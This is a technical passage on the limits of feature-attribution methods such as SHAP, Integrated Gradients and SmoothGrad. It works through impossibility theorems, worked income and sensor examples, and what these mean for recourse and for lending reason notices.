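SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not smooth the gradient, and they account for the whole output. They have a different problem with faithfulness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which PNAS published in 2024, prove that such attributions can be no better than guessing at questions about the model's behaviour near an input. The theorem has four premises:

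- The attribution is complete, meaning that the scores sum to the output minus the average output over a baseline.
- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviour.

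Now suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. The user applies any rule that looks only at the attribution. Let the specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right about models of the first kind, and the sensitivity its worst-case chance for the second kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

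Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can improve on one without giving up at least as much of the other.

Two models can receive the same attribution even though they respond in opposite ways to a change in the input. Suppose each model scores applicants on income alone. Model A scores $0.1x$, where $x$ is income in tens of thousands of dollars. Model B's score rises from zero by 0.12 per ten thousand dollars up to an income of 55,000 dollars, then falls at the same rate. Both score 0.6 at 60,000 dollars. With a baseline of zero, SHAP and Integrated Gradients attribute 0.6 to income in both models, because completeness requires a single feature to receive the whole change in score from the baseline. But a raise would increase the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. The raw gradient does distinguish the two models, since it is 0.1 for A and −0.12 for B.

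A robustness guarantee does not help here. Both models and their attributions change by at most 0.12 per ten thousand dollars, so both explanations are provably robust. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the impossibility remains even if the class contains only models with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

The theorem describes the worst case, which real networks need not resemble. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a second result about the models $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is a standard normal number. They state that at $x=1$ a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time, provided the baseline average of $X^n$ lies between one half and 1. This is false as printed, because with $n=2$ and a single baseline point at 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2 per cent of the time. The claim holds for $n=2$ if the baseline also averages zero.

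Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The changes covered 10 per cent of the feature's range in each direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

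Several things lie outside the theorem:

- For linear models, most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly.
- The raw gradient answers questions about small enough neighbourhoods without error.
- SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, although the image experiments show that they can fail too.
- Someone who can query the model can skip the attribution and test the changes of interest directly.

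Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the last option for a model with ten features and a Lipschitz constant of 1. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a 5 per cent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For the ripple model, scoring the applicant at 42,000 and 52,000 dollars takes only two evaluations and shows behaviour that SmoothGrad does not.

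*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its own impossibility result as more surprising because it concerns very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. But model B is also simple, with only two linear pieces, so the contrast is smaller than the paper suggests. As a solution, the paper proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

### Correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the features' importance in the trained model, measured for instance by the average size of their SHAP values. It is stable if retraining does not change it, and complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. This sense of completeness is different from the requirement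 that scores sum to the output.

The only substantial premise is the Rashomon property, which holds if equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. Suppose one model ranks income above debt and another ranks debt above income. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it has to use the same order for both models, so it contradicts one of the models and is not faithful.

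If two temperature sensors always give the same readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, then the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ make identical predictions, but their gradients are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. Each gradient is constant, so each explanation has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Retraining can still move all the credit from one sensor to the other.

Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the premises, but not that trained models satisfy those premises. In the abstract, they claim that ranking collinear features is a coin flip, which is true only if the features are interchangeable. If one of two correlated features is clearly more important in every good model, the Rashomon property fails for that pair and their ranking can be stable.

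Their method, DASH, avoids the problem by giving up completeness. It averages SHAP importances over many retrained models and reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small to trust. If $\Delta$ is the average gap between the features and $s$ is its standard deviation across models, separating them takes about $2.71\,s^2/\Delta^2$ models. A gap of half a standard deviation takes 11 models, and a gap of a tenth takes 271. Interchangeable features have a gap of zero, so no number of models will separate them.

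DASH has the same weakness as SmoothGrad, except that it averages over retrained models instead of noisy inputs. The averaged importances of the two sensors are equal even if the monitoring system in use is $x_1$, which would not detect a failure of the second sensor. The average describes the training procedure, but an engineer deciding which sensor to repair needs the gradient of the system in use.

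The theorem compares different models, so it does not limit robustness to changes in the input. It also does not affect training methods that always produce the same model. For example, ridge regression always gives two identical features equal weights, so a faithful explanation ranks them as tied.

### The case for local averages

Defenders of smoothing can reply that a local average is the right answer to a reasonable question. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves define recourse, the question of how to obtain a better outcome, in terms of averages. Increasing a feature is the better choice if the average output over the next $\delta$ above the current value exceeds the average over the $\delta$ below it. For a continuous model, the difference between the two averages is

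$$\int_{-\delta}^{\delta}\Bigl(1-\frac{|u|}{\delta}\Bigr)\,f'(x+u)\,du.$$

This is a weighted sum of gradients around the input, like SmoothGrad but with weights that decrease linearly instead of following a bell curve. For the ripple model with $\delta=0.2$, it is positive at every input, so increasing $x$ is always the better choice. SmoothGrad at $\sigma=0.2$ is also positive everywhere, but the raw gradient has the wrong sign at a third of inputs. With $\delta=0.02$, the raw gradient is more accurate, and SmoothGrad has the wrong sign at about a third of inputs. In models with several features, noise should be added only to the feature in question, because recourse changes one feature and standard SmoothGrad varies them all.

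*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* similarly argues that auditing needs faithfulness, but that a robust explanation capturing the overall trend may be more useful to someone reasoning about alternatives.

Some questions, however, have answers that must change abruptly as the input changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) that continuous attributions can fail to provide recourse at some inputs. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a tank is between 40 and 60 degrees. The quickest way to stop it is to cool the tank at 49 degrees and to heat it at 51. An attribution whose sign gives the direction has to change sign between those temperatures. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them, and there it gives no direction. Making the attribution more robust only widens the range of temperatures at which it indicates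 the direction weakly.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the defenders a more general argument. They regard faithfulness as an incompletely specified requirement that can be tested only after someone decides what the explanation means, which inputs to compare and how to combine the results. They prove that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. These tests include sufficiency, which measures how much of the output remains when the model sees only the selected features, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output drops when those features are removed.

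Suppose a monitoring system outputs the higher of two temperature readings plus a tenth of a humidity reading, and all three readings are 1. Selecting the first thermometer does well on sufficiency, because its reading alone gives 1.0 of the total 1.1, but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing it changes nothing while the second thermometer still works. Selecting humidity does worse on sufficiency, because it gives only 0.1 alone, but better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the output to 1.0. Both tests are valid, but an engineer planning for sensor failures needs comprehensiveness.

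This argument supports smoothing only if the user states the question first. Otherwise someone can defend any explanation, even a constant one, by choosing a question to fit it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, suggest that robust and reproducible interpretations may ultimately yield faithfulness. Robustness alone cannot do this, since a constant explanation is robust without being faithful, but they also require interpretations to be falsifiable and to predict behaviour, and a constant explanation fails to predict behaviour. A good question also does not protect against deception. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone can build a model to mislead these methods, and a proof of robustness does not rule this out.

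In lending, the law settles part of the question, because US lenders must send people they refuse a notice that accurately lists the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine these notices. The ripple model refuses the applicant who earns 52,000 dollars, and a notice based on SmoothGrad would list "income too low" as the reason. This is useful advice, since the model would approve the same person at 60,000 dollars. But it would also have approved them at 42,000, and neither the applicant nor a regulator would have any reason to suspect this from the notice.
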